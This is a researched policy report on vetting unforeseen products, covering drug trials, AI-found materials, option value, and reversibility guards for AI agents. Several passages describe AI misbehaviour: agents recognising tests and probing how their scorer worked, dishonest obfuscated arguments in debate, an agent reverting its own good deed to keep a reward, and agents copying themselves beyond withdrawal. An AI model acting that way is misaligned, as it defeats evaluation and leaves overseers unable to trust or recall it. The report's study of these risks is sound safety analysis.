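Another approach divides a question that is too big for the judge into pieces the judge can handle. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then summarising those summaries, and so on. The experiment shows why decomposition is attractive, since people could judge each step by checking only a few pages instead of reading the whole book. Readers who knew the whole book rated the results as highly as an average human summary only about 5% of the time, though today's models are much better at summarising.

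But small errors accumulate. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps and a judge has a 99% chance of being right about each, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 verdicts are right is only 37%. A dishonest argument can also contain so many plausible steps that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the wrong one, even though the judge knows there must be one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In a 2025 variant of debate meant to address this problem, one player breaks the claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. The case for this variant is so far mainly theoretical.

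Some faults come from how parts interact. An aircraft wing can shake itself apart at high speed, a failure called flutter, even if its skin, spars and control surfaces each pass inspection. Flutter depends on how these parts move together in the airflow, so engineers have to test the assembled aircraft. If they don't know that flutter exists, inspecting the parts separately won't reveal it.

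## What do drug and materials approval show about vetting unforeseen products?

Nobody can work out what a molecule will do in a patient by inspecting its atoms, so drug developers have to test the whole molecule. Regulators have approved many drugs that nobody fully understood. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Pfizer first tested sildenafil, now sold as Viagra for erectile dysfunction, as a treatment for chest pain. Approval rests mainly on what a molecule does in people, so it matters little to a regulator whether the molecule came from a chemist, an accident or an AI system.

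### What each phase tests

A developer first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then sends the FDA the results, the manufacturing details and a plan for the first trial. The agency has 30 days to review them and can stop a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes the trials that follow. The last column of the table comes from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which covers 2014 to 2023.

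| Phase | People | Length | Main question | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy | Several months | What dose can people tolerate? | 47% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | 28% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it help patients? | 55% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Do rarer or later harms appear? | |

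Of the drugs that reach an application for approval, 92% are marketed. Multiplying that rate by the success rates for the three trial phases gives 6.7%, so about 67 of every 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1 become medicines. The FDA's guide gives different rates (70%, 33% and 25–30%), but multiplying them gives about the same result. Success also varies by field, and Chancellor (2024) puts it at 19.1% for blood diseases and 4.5% for lung diseases, the lowest of any field.

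Animal tests miss many of the problems that drugs later show in people. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, estimate that 80–91% of the drugs that entered trials since the 1960s failed, and that 77% of the failures had biological causes, such as toxicity or lack of effect. They cite an estimate that animal studies identify only 19% of serious side effects in people. Some of these researchers belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments, but the overall failure rate agrees with the industry's own figures.

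Developers limit the harm from bad surprises by raising exposure in stages. In London in 2006, six healthy men received the antibody TGN1412 over little more than an hour, at about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. Nobody had predicted the reaction. The small first trial kept it to six people, but a pause after the first volunteer would have protected the other five. European guidance now advises giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before treating the next.

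### Rentosertib, a drug found with AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to look for a protein that a drug could act on. Its software ranked TNIK first, an enzyme that researchers had studied mainly in cancer. Other AI software then generated molecules to block the enzyme. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with one part of the enzyme and fill a deep pocket in it with a water-repelling group.

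Insilico's search was narrow, because people chose the disease and the software looked for a target and then a molecule. The same molecule would have faced the same trials if an open-ended search had found it.

According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), the company took about 18 months to go from target to candidate drug, and tested the drug for safety in 78 healthy volunteers. The phase 2a trial, an early patient study, enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's account, says the researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three doses of rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving which.

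The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 patients on placebo (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6).

The difference between the groups is about 119 mL. If the two averages are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 250 mL, so the difference could be due to chance. The measurements are also noisy, as two patients' readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, five times the apparent effect of the drug.

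The safety results were less reassuring than the lung results. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, a standard drug for the disease. Only 67% of patients on the highest dose (12 of 18) completed the trial, compared with 88% on placebo. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (PUMCH, 2025), from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, adds that all side effects resolved once patients stopped taking the drug.

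Ziritaxestat, an earlier drug for the same disease, shows that a drug can do well in phase 2a and still fail. *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment* reports that over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 25 mL in patients on ziritaxestat and fell by 70 mL in those on placebo. That trial had only 23 patients, according to *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Two large phase 3 trials then found no benefit and more deaths among treated patients. An independent data-monitoring committee halted both in 2021, according to *Beyond attenuation*. A third drug, pamrevlumab, cut the loss of lung capacity by about 70% in phase 2 but also failed in phase 3.

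Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in the phase 3 trial of its AI-developed drug. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, calls the design "surprisingly traditional". The trial compares the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The company expects first results in December 2029 and, if they are good, approval in September 2030.

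The company identified the target at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take nearly 11 years. AI-assisted discovery took a year and a half of that. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, says that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Even a successful trial will leave rare harms undetected. If all 320 patients took the drug and none had a given side effect, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate of nearly 1 in 100. About half the patients in such a trial usually receive the placebo, which would raise the limit to nearly 1 in 50.

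### Are AI-found drugs better?

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares drugs that small companies developed with and without AI. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI-assisted drugs succeeded in phase 1, well above the rate for comparable drugs. In phase 2 they did no better than the others. The group of AI-assisted drugs was small, and too few had been through phase 3 to judge how they perform there.

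Most of these companies used AI to design a molecule against a target that biologists already knew. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be tolerable, which is mainly what phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and even a well-designed molecule won't help if its target is wrong for the disease. AI that picks targets, as Insilico's did, might eventually raise phase 2 success rates, but there are too few results to know.

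### When AI supplies part of the evidence

Regulators care more about AI used to produce evidence about a drug than AI used to discover one. FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI in animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it leaves out AI for drug discovery.

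The draft sets out seven steps for establishing whether a model's output is credible for one stated use, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2025). The developer states the question, defines what the model will do, rates the risk, plans the tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough. The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

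In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial patients can go home instead of staying under observation. The risk is high because a wrong answer could kill someone. In another example, a model checks how full the vials are on a production line, but the manufacturer also measures samples before releasing each batch. The second model needs less evidence because those measurements are likely to catch its mistakes.

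The FDA had not finalised the draft by May 2026, according to Roland. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles, which call for a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, and managing a model throughout its life. The principles are general and set no pass marks. In July the FDA's drug centre had new AI guidance on its list of documents planned for the year (RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). But Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left the agency's plans uncertain.

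European regulators are more explicit about systems that change. In a 2024 paper on AI in medicines, the EMA rejected models that keep learning during late-stage trials, because the developer must fix the method of analysis before seeing the results. A 2025 draft EU rule on drug manufacturing would allow only frozen models, which give the same output each time for the same input, for critical work. So drug regulators accept molecules found by any kind of search, but they don't want the tools that measure those molecules to change during use.

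### GNoME and the A-Lab

Materials science also has many machine-generated candidates. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published GNoME, a neural network that predicts a crystal's energy from its structure. The researchers generated candidate crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones, and used the network to pick the promising ones. They then checked these with a slower physics calculation and used the results to train the network further.

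A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known compounds. Many of these no longer counted as stable once GNoME found lower-energy alternatives, which left about 381,000. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the 381,000 predicted crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. Many contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules out most uses. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the compounds materials before anyone had shown that they were useful. GNoME predicts that crystals could exist, which is a much lower standard than a drug candidate has to meet before phase 1.

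On the same day, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues then reanalysed the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automatic X-ray analysis was often poor, and they thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known substances. The predicted structures gave each metal its own place in a repeating pattern, but similar metals often share places at random, and chemists had already made these disordered versions. The difference is visible in X-ray data, but the software missed it.

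Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* has since corrected the paper, reducing the count to 36 compounds out of 57 and removing the word "novel" from the title. The A-Lab could evidently make many of its target compounds, but its claim to discovery failed because the automatic checker was the weakest part of the laboratory.

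That mistake did little harm because nobody had built anything from the powders. It would matter more in a safety assessment, because test results apply to a particular substance. A company that misidentifies what it made may rely on sound test results from a different substance.

### Approving an alloy or a chemical

If one of these predictions leads to a new alloy for aircraft, US aviation rules require manufacturers to base the alloy's design strength on tests and statistics. If the failure of a single part could make the structure fail, at least 99% of the alloy must be stronger than the design value, with 95% confidence. If other parts would take over the load, 90% is enough.

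Engineers can meet the stricter requirement without assuming anything about how strength varies. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, they need to break 299 specimens and use the lowest result as the design value. The 90% requirement takes 29 specimens.

If strength follows a bell curve, engineers can test fewer specimens. They take the average and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple shrinks as they test more specimens. For an alloy with an average strength of 500 megapascals (MPa) and a standard deviation of 10 MPa, the 99% value is about 460 MPa after 10 tests and 473 MPa after 100. With less evidence, engineers have to assume a lower strength and make the part heavier, so uncertainty adds weight where a regulator might otherwise have to approve or reject the material.

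The specimens must come from several batches, because 299 pieces of one ingot may share a fault. Engineers also have to test separately for fatigue, corrosion and cracking, which takes longer than testing strength. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated in 2011 that a new class of material typically takes 10 to 20 years to get from early research to first use.

How an alloy is made matters much more than how it was discovered. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney disclosed that contaminated metal powder could make some of its engine discs crack early, and airlines grounded hundreds of aircraft for inspections. The alloy was approved, but some of the metal in the engines differed from the metal that had been tested.

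Chemicals face a lighter check than drugs. Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with safety data. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, much as drug trials grow from phase to phase. In the United States, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical.

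US law doesn't require standard tests before that notice, so the EPA often estimates a new chemical's hazards from those of similar ones. That method is weakest for a chemical with no close relatives, which is the kind an inventive search is supposed to find. Approval by tonnage also assumes that small amounts do little harm and that a company can stop in time. These assumptions may not hold for a chemical that persists in the environment.

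### What carries over to other machine inventions

Drug and materials approval both show that an authority can vet a product without understanding how it was invented or even how it works. The authority needs a fixed product, a clear measure of success and tests under conditions close to real use. An enzyme, a battery material or a medical device whose design is fixed could go through the same kind of staged testing.

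Some methods from drug trials would also help with less familiar products. Drug developers commit in advance to a definition of success, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result later. A committee independent of the developer can stop a trial. Comparison with a placebo shows what would have happened without the drug. When a self-driving car brakes, engineers often have to reconstruct from logs what would have happened otherwise.

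Drug testing also relies on the molecule staying the same from phase 1 to phase 3, and changing it normally means starting again. Medical device makers, by contrast, can change their software under a plan approved in advance. If an agent rewrites its tools during a trial, the results apply to a version that no longer exists.

A drug also can't tell that it is in a trial. Doctors hide who is receiving it because their own and patients' expectations can distort the results, but they don't have to worry that the drug will behave well only to get approved. A capable AI agent might recognise a test, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to learn how their scorer worked.

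Raising exposure in stages also works less well for agents. Harm from a drug usually rises with the dose, so a low dose gives some warning of what a higher one will do, though TGN1412 shows that the warning can fail. A low dose of an agent is harder to define. Expanding from ten users to a thousand tests the same behaviour on more people, but giving the agent a new tool may let it do something it could not do before.

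Withdrawal is the last safeguard in drug approval, and it protects only future patients. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when a trial showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million people had taken it. Merck could at least stop selling the tablets and know that nobody would make more. An AI agent that had copied itself elsewhere, or a design that anyone could download, would be harder to withdraw.

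### Does approval capacity become the limit?

An open-ended system may produce thousands of candidates, while an authority can examine a few dozen. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try to make all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals, and a first attempt at synthesis comes long before the tests on an alloy.

People are the scarce resource in drug testing. Suppose AI adds 1,000 candidates a year, that they succeed at recent average rates, and that each needs 60 volunteers in phase 1, 200 if it reaches phase 2 and 1,500 if it reaches phase 3. They would produce about 67 medicines and require about 350,000 volunteers and at least 1,600 trials. Muscara and Noll (2026), in *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, count 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main goal in 2025, 11% fewer than the year before.

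Recruitment for clinical trials is already slow. Insilico expects to take more than two years to enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites, or about one patient per site every four months. Roland reports that development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade, partly because of slow enrolment. Chemical regulators are behind as well. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office blamed the EPA's missed deadlines on gaps in workforce planning. On this evidence, approval is already the limit, and faster invention will only increase the number of products waiting for it.

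The opposite answer is that capacity can grow and better candidates need less of it. If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate, companies could get the same 67 medicines from 500 candidates. But the number of volunteers would fall only from about 350,000 to 274,000, because every drug that passes phase 2 still needs a large phase 3 trial.

Drug trials need fewer patients when they share a placebo group. Testing ten drugs separately, with 160 patients on each drug and 160 on each placebo, takes 3,200 patients. Testing them together against a single placebo group takes 1,760. Britain's RECOVERY trial similarly compared several Covid-19 treatments with a shared usual-care group, and found within about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives.

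AI can also speed up the paperwork. Bilodeau describes Elsa, a language model that FDA staff use to write and summarise reports, and the agency's plans to use AI agents in reviews before approval. An FDA pilot would test whether AI can improve early trials, but companies and academics have asked the agency to clarify the pilot's aims (RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*).

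Money, shared trials and AI can shorten the queue, but they can't speed up a 52-week trial. Capacity is therefore likely to remain the limit for products whose harms take time to appear, such as long-term medicines and aircraft alloys. Approval can keep up with invention where checks are quick, as with a proof or code that has a complete specification.

A long queue also makes the standard of proof harder to maintain. As with any imperfect checker, the more ineffective drugs reach phase 3, the more will pass a trial by luck. In its guide, the FDA asks for two large controlled trials, though it often accepts one with supporting evidence. As a search produces more candidates, the second trial becomes more useful, but finding patients for it becomes harder.

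Delay also harms patients. Many people diagnosed with pulmonary fibrosis in 2026 will die before September 2030, even if rentosertib works. But the same kind of delay kept ziritaxestat, which looked about as promising after 12 weeks, from everyone outside its trials.

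## Should the test be whether mistakes can be undone and contained?

Regulators accept years of delay in approving a drug because it can do harm that nobody can repair. The case for a long delay would be weaker if people could quickly fix a product's mistakes. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with little supervision, proposes that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. Spread matters too, because a fault does less damage in one warehouse than in every warehouse. Under such a rule, an assessor would ask how bad the worst result could be, how far it could spread and whether people could reverse it, without having to predict what an open-ended system will produce.

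### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists worked out part of the reasoning for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced what economists now call option value, or quasi-option value, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the idea out in a model with two periods. A community can preserve a piece of land or develop it, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the community learns what development is really worth. The two choices in the first period have these values:

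V(preserve) = B₁(preserve) + E[max(B₂(preserve), B₂(develop))]

V(develop) = B₁(develop) + E[B₂(develop)].

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, and E is the average over everything the community might learn. Only the first line contains a maximum, because only a community that has preserved the land can still choose.

Suppose the land is a marsh, and preserving it is worth 0 in both periods. Developing it earns 10 in the first period. In the second, it earns 60 if the town turns out not to need the marsh for flood protection and loses 40 if it does, with equal chances. Developing now is worth 10 + 10 = 20 on average. Waiting is worth 30 on average, because the town will develop the marsh only if it doesn't need it. A planner who ignored what the town would learn would value waiting at only 10, the average second-period benefit, and would drain the marsh now. The option value is 30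 − 10 = 20.

Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this option value from the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for business investments, which Fisher had treated as equivalent. The option value of 20 is what learning is worth to a community that waits. Dixit and Pindyck's value, which is 10 here, is the community's net gain from waiting after subtracting the first period's income. Someone deciding whether to hold a product back needs this net figure.

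Now suppose the town could restore a drained marsh at a cost of c. Developing at once would then be worth 40 − c/2, which beats waiting if c is below 20. So it can make sense to try something even when a mistake would cost money to undo.

The OECD notes that option value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. With an invention such as a new material, a small trial that people can stop might teach them a lot about how it behaves in use, while shelving it for years may teach them nothing about that.

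### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in 1980 that the chance to learn usually comes too late. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells the example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Today the effects are plain, and change is slow and expensive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the time a technology's effects are clear, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed around it.

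Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve this, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. Mistakes should be quick and cheap to discover, cost little, and be quick to fix. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes some of the practical advice that follows, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Companies that launch self-driving cars in one district first are doing something similar.

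Open-endedness sharpens the dilemma, because an early assessment goes out of date while people come to depend on the system more.

### Agents that avoid what they cannot undo

AI researchers have tried to build this caution into agents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward whenever its actions put possible states of the world out of reach. The penalty is proportional to

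d = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states s. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The current state is c, and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.

An agent that needs to move a box out of its way can be penalized by the fraction of states its move puts out of reach. Suppose ten states are reachable if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box sideways puts one out of reach, for a penalty of 0.1, and pushing it into a corner puts six out of reach, for a penalty of 0.6. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can return exactly to the baseline, is 1 in both cases, because even after the sideways push the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box. Krakovna and colleagues tested both penalties in a small grid game where the best possible score was 1.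 Agents with the graded penalty scored close to 1. Agents with the crude penalty took the short route, pushed the box into the corner and scored 0, as did agents with no penalty.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. In another game, a person was about to eat a plate of sushi from a conveyor belt. An agent that compared the world with its starting state took the plate away, because eating the sushi is irreversible. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. An agent that compared the world with what would have happened had it never acted collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action avoided both problems. But the method needed a perfect simulator and the distances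 between all pairs of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, let an agent learn from experience which actions it can undo. They define an action's reversibility as the chance that the agent, acting as well as possible, gets back to the earlier state. That is hard to calculate, so they trained a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. Intact vases always come before broken ones, so a confident prediction suggests an irreversible change. When an action is easy to undo, the network can't tell the order, and the score is about 0.5. They also proved that the chance of getting back is at most twice the score, as long as the agent keeps behaving as it did when the data were collected.

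One experiment used a game where walking on grass ruins it. A filter trained on random play blocked every action it scored below 0.2 for reversibility. The agent learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, even during training, though it learned more slowly than an agent without the filter.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) point out in *Learning to Undo* that if an agent seldom revisits a situation, the network can misclassify reversible actions as irreversible and vice versa. This matters for inventive systems because a system that keeps entering new situations will always have little data about the one it is in. Their agent also takes back moves that turn out much worse than expected, which cut its falls from a simulated cliff by more than 99.8%. The simulator undid these moves by returning the agent to where it had been standing, which nobody can do at a real cliff.

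### Agents that use real tools

By 2026 the question had become practical, because AI agents were editing files, sending messages and making payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's knowledge from its effects on the world. Developers can always roll back the knowledge by truncating the agent's working memory, but they can only sometimes roll back the effects.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They classed about 62% of the tools as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched. Most of the rest were more severe than the draft labels.

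Waghmare and Sufi call an action fully restorable only if someone has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing the action can cause damage. In their experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the second writer's work. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work, but it had to leave the file unchanged when both writers had changed the same line. A backup therefore gives less assurance once other people have built on the mistake.

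### Microbes, mosquitoes and toads

Biologists have long matched their precautions to the harm a mistake could do. US laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The level depends on how ill a microbe makes people, how it spreads, and whether doctors can treat or prevent the disease. A newly found microbe that closely resembles a level 4 one stays at level 4 until researchers have enough data to move it.

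Researchers can do quite unpredictable work in such laboratories because containment limits the consequences, but containment can fail. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through faulty drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Officials ended the outbreak by culling herds.

EU law applies the idea to releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment. Developers are supposed to reduce containment and increase the scale of release step by step, taking each step only if the earlier ones show that it is safe. This approach suits organisms that die out by themselves. In 2021 the company Oxitec began releasing male mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. They carry a gene that kills their female offspring before they mature, and the gene should fade from the wild population if the releases stop.

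A gene drive, by contrast, is a genetic change that an organism passes to nearly all its offspring instead of half, so it can spread through a whole population from a small start. A strong gene drive released in a field trial might spread beyond the test site. The stepwise method then loses its most useful step, the small outdoor test, and researchers have to rely on cage experiments and computer models.

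The release of cane toads in Australia was a mistake that could not be undone. In 1935 scientists working for Queensland's sugar industry brought about 100 toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released more than 2,000 of their young to eat the beetles that were damaging the cane. The toads did little to control the beetles. Australia now has an estimated 200 million of them, and their poison kills native predators that try to eat them. The government banned further releases for a time after a retired entomologist objected, but the toads were already breeding in the wild and could not be recalled.

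Irreversible releases can also succeed. By the 1920s, prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, had overrun a vast area of eastern Australia. Scientists released an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus, after checking that they would not eat crops. Within about a decade, the caterpillars had destroyed most of the cactus. Nobody could have recalled the moths either. A rule against everything irreversible would have kept out both the toads and the moths, so it is better to use irreversibility to decide how much evidence to demand. Spread needs the same attention, because the moth later reached Florida from the Caribbean, where people had also introduced it, and now attacks Florida's native cacti.

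The table places some uses of unpredictable systems by these two measures.

| Use | Can people undo a mistake? | How far can it spread? | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula that assigns jobs in one data centre | Yes, by restoring the old formula | Not beyond the data centre | A trial run |
| A driving update for a fleet of cars | The software yes, a fatal crash no | To every car that receives it | Strong, with release in stages |
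| An untested drug for one dying patient | Often not | Not beyond the patient | Laboratory, animal and dose data, and consent |
| A flight controller that invents manoeuvres with passengers on board | No | To everyone on board, and perhaps on the ground | As much as for any flight control system |
| A self-limiting mosquito | Mostly, by stopping releases | Through nearby populations for some generations | Cage tests, then small field trials |
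| A gene drive | Probably not | Possibly through a whole species | More than a field trial can safely supply |

The criterion lets a data centre experiment, but it doesn't help with a flight controller or many other high-stakes uses, because nobody can undo a death. It is more useful for sorting the jobs within a dangerous field. An airline, for example, could let an open-ended AI system rearrange its spare-parts store long before letting one fly a plane.

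### What nobody can take back

Physical containment doesn't ensure safety when the dangerous product is information. In 2022, researchers at a small American drug-discovery company reported that, for a conference on chemical and biological threats, they had set a drug-design model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them and withheld the details. A sealed laboratory would not have contained the danger, because the product was a list, and once people have read such a list, its disclosure can't be undone.

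Part of the answer is to treat disclosure as the irreversible act. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A list that only a few people hold can still be destroyed. Developers could also try to stop the search from finding dangerous results. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a benchmark in which an open-ended search must produce good results in some categories without ever finding good ones in forbidden categories.

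Secrecy has drawbacks too, and Ecoffet and colleagues point to fields that have had to manage them. People who find a security flaw in software often tell its maker first, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Delaying publication helps much less with a new poison, because nobody can patch the human body as they can software. All these measures also depend on someone recognising the danger, so a result that looks harmless to every reviewer will be published with the others.

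### Predicting whether a mistake can be undone

Judging whether an open-ended system's mistakes can be undone requires predicting what the system will do, which the proposal was supposed to spare assessors from. Croy makes this objection to Collingridge. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring or correcting it. Correctable designs also cost money, and a developer can't tell how much to spend on them without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be.

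Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show how such a forecast can go wrong. Manufacturers adopted them as refrigerants in the 1930s because they were stable and not poisonous, and few people then would have expected a leaking refrigerator to cause harm that was hard to undo. But the same stability let CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, but scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover only in about the 2060s.

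Collingridge answered that engineers can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This works for a program that can only open and close one valve, since engineers can work out the worst it could do. They can also assume the worst about anything unfamiliar. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme treats a tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible until someone shows otherwise, much as laboratories assume the worst about relatives of Ebola.

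The answer works less well for a new chemical or organism, whose effects depend on everything it touches. An assessor who assumed the worst would treat almost every novel product as irreversible, so meeting the criterion would take about as much evidence as regulators ask for now. Croy settles for a weaker rule, that developers should always include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. Following that rule takes less foresight, but an authority couldn't use it to decide whether to approve the other options.

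### Small steps that add up

Suppose a hospital lets a system take over one scheduling task, then another, then the ordering of tests. At first, the hospital could reverse each change within a day. After ten years, the staff who knew how to do the work have retired, and the hospital can no longer go back.

Checking steps one at a time can miss this. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a guard that looks for a way to undo an agent's action before allowing it. Experts in the field score each kind of action from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, and the guard blocks anything below 0.80. Ten steps that score 0.9 each would pass. But if those scores were independent chances of a successful recovery, the chance of undoing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A guard that multiplied the scores would block the third step,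 where the product falls below 0.80.

Two harmless steps can also be harmful in combination, as when an agent reads a private file and then sends a message. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks what the agent has read and then treats outgoing actions as irreversible unless their destination is on an approved list. On recordings of agents under attack, it flagged all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra detections came from treating web page fetches as possible leaks, so the improvement depends heavily on that choice.

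The general remedy is to measure change from a fixed date as well as from the previous step, and to set a limit on the total change. Organisations can also rehearse going back. A hospital that runs its schedules by hand for one day every few months would find out early if it was losing the ability to do so. Rehearsals take staff time, which is one reason a hospital might give them up.

### When waiting does the damage

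Refusing to act can be as irreversible as acting. A patient may die while a drug that could have helped is still in trials, and a species may go extinct during an environmental review. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their method, which treats doing nothing as harmless. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash. The method would therefore not penalize the agent for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

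Blocking actions can also reduce how many tasks a model completes. Kang and colleagues tested their guard with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average success rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. One weak model improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while a much stronger one fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on shop tasks. These scores count completed tasks and don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

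The marsh example can account for this. Suppose that leaving the marsh alone costs the town 15 in the first period, perhaps because mosquitoes there are spreading disease. Waiting is then worth −15 + 30 = 15, less than the 20 from draining it at once, so the town should drain it even though it can't reverse the decision. The OECD points out that policies can also impose irreversible costs, for example when a firm has to buy equipment that has no other use. An authority therefore has to count permanent losses on both sides of a decision.

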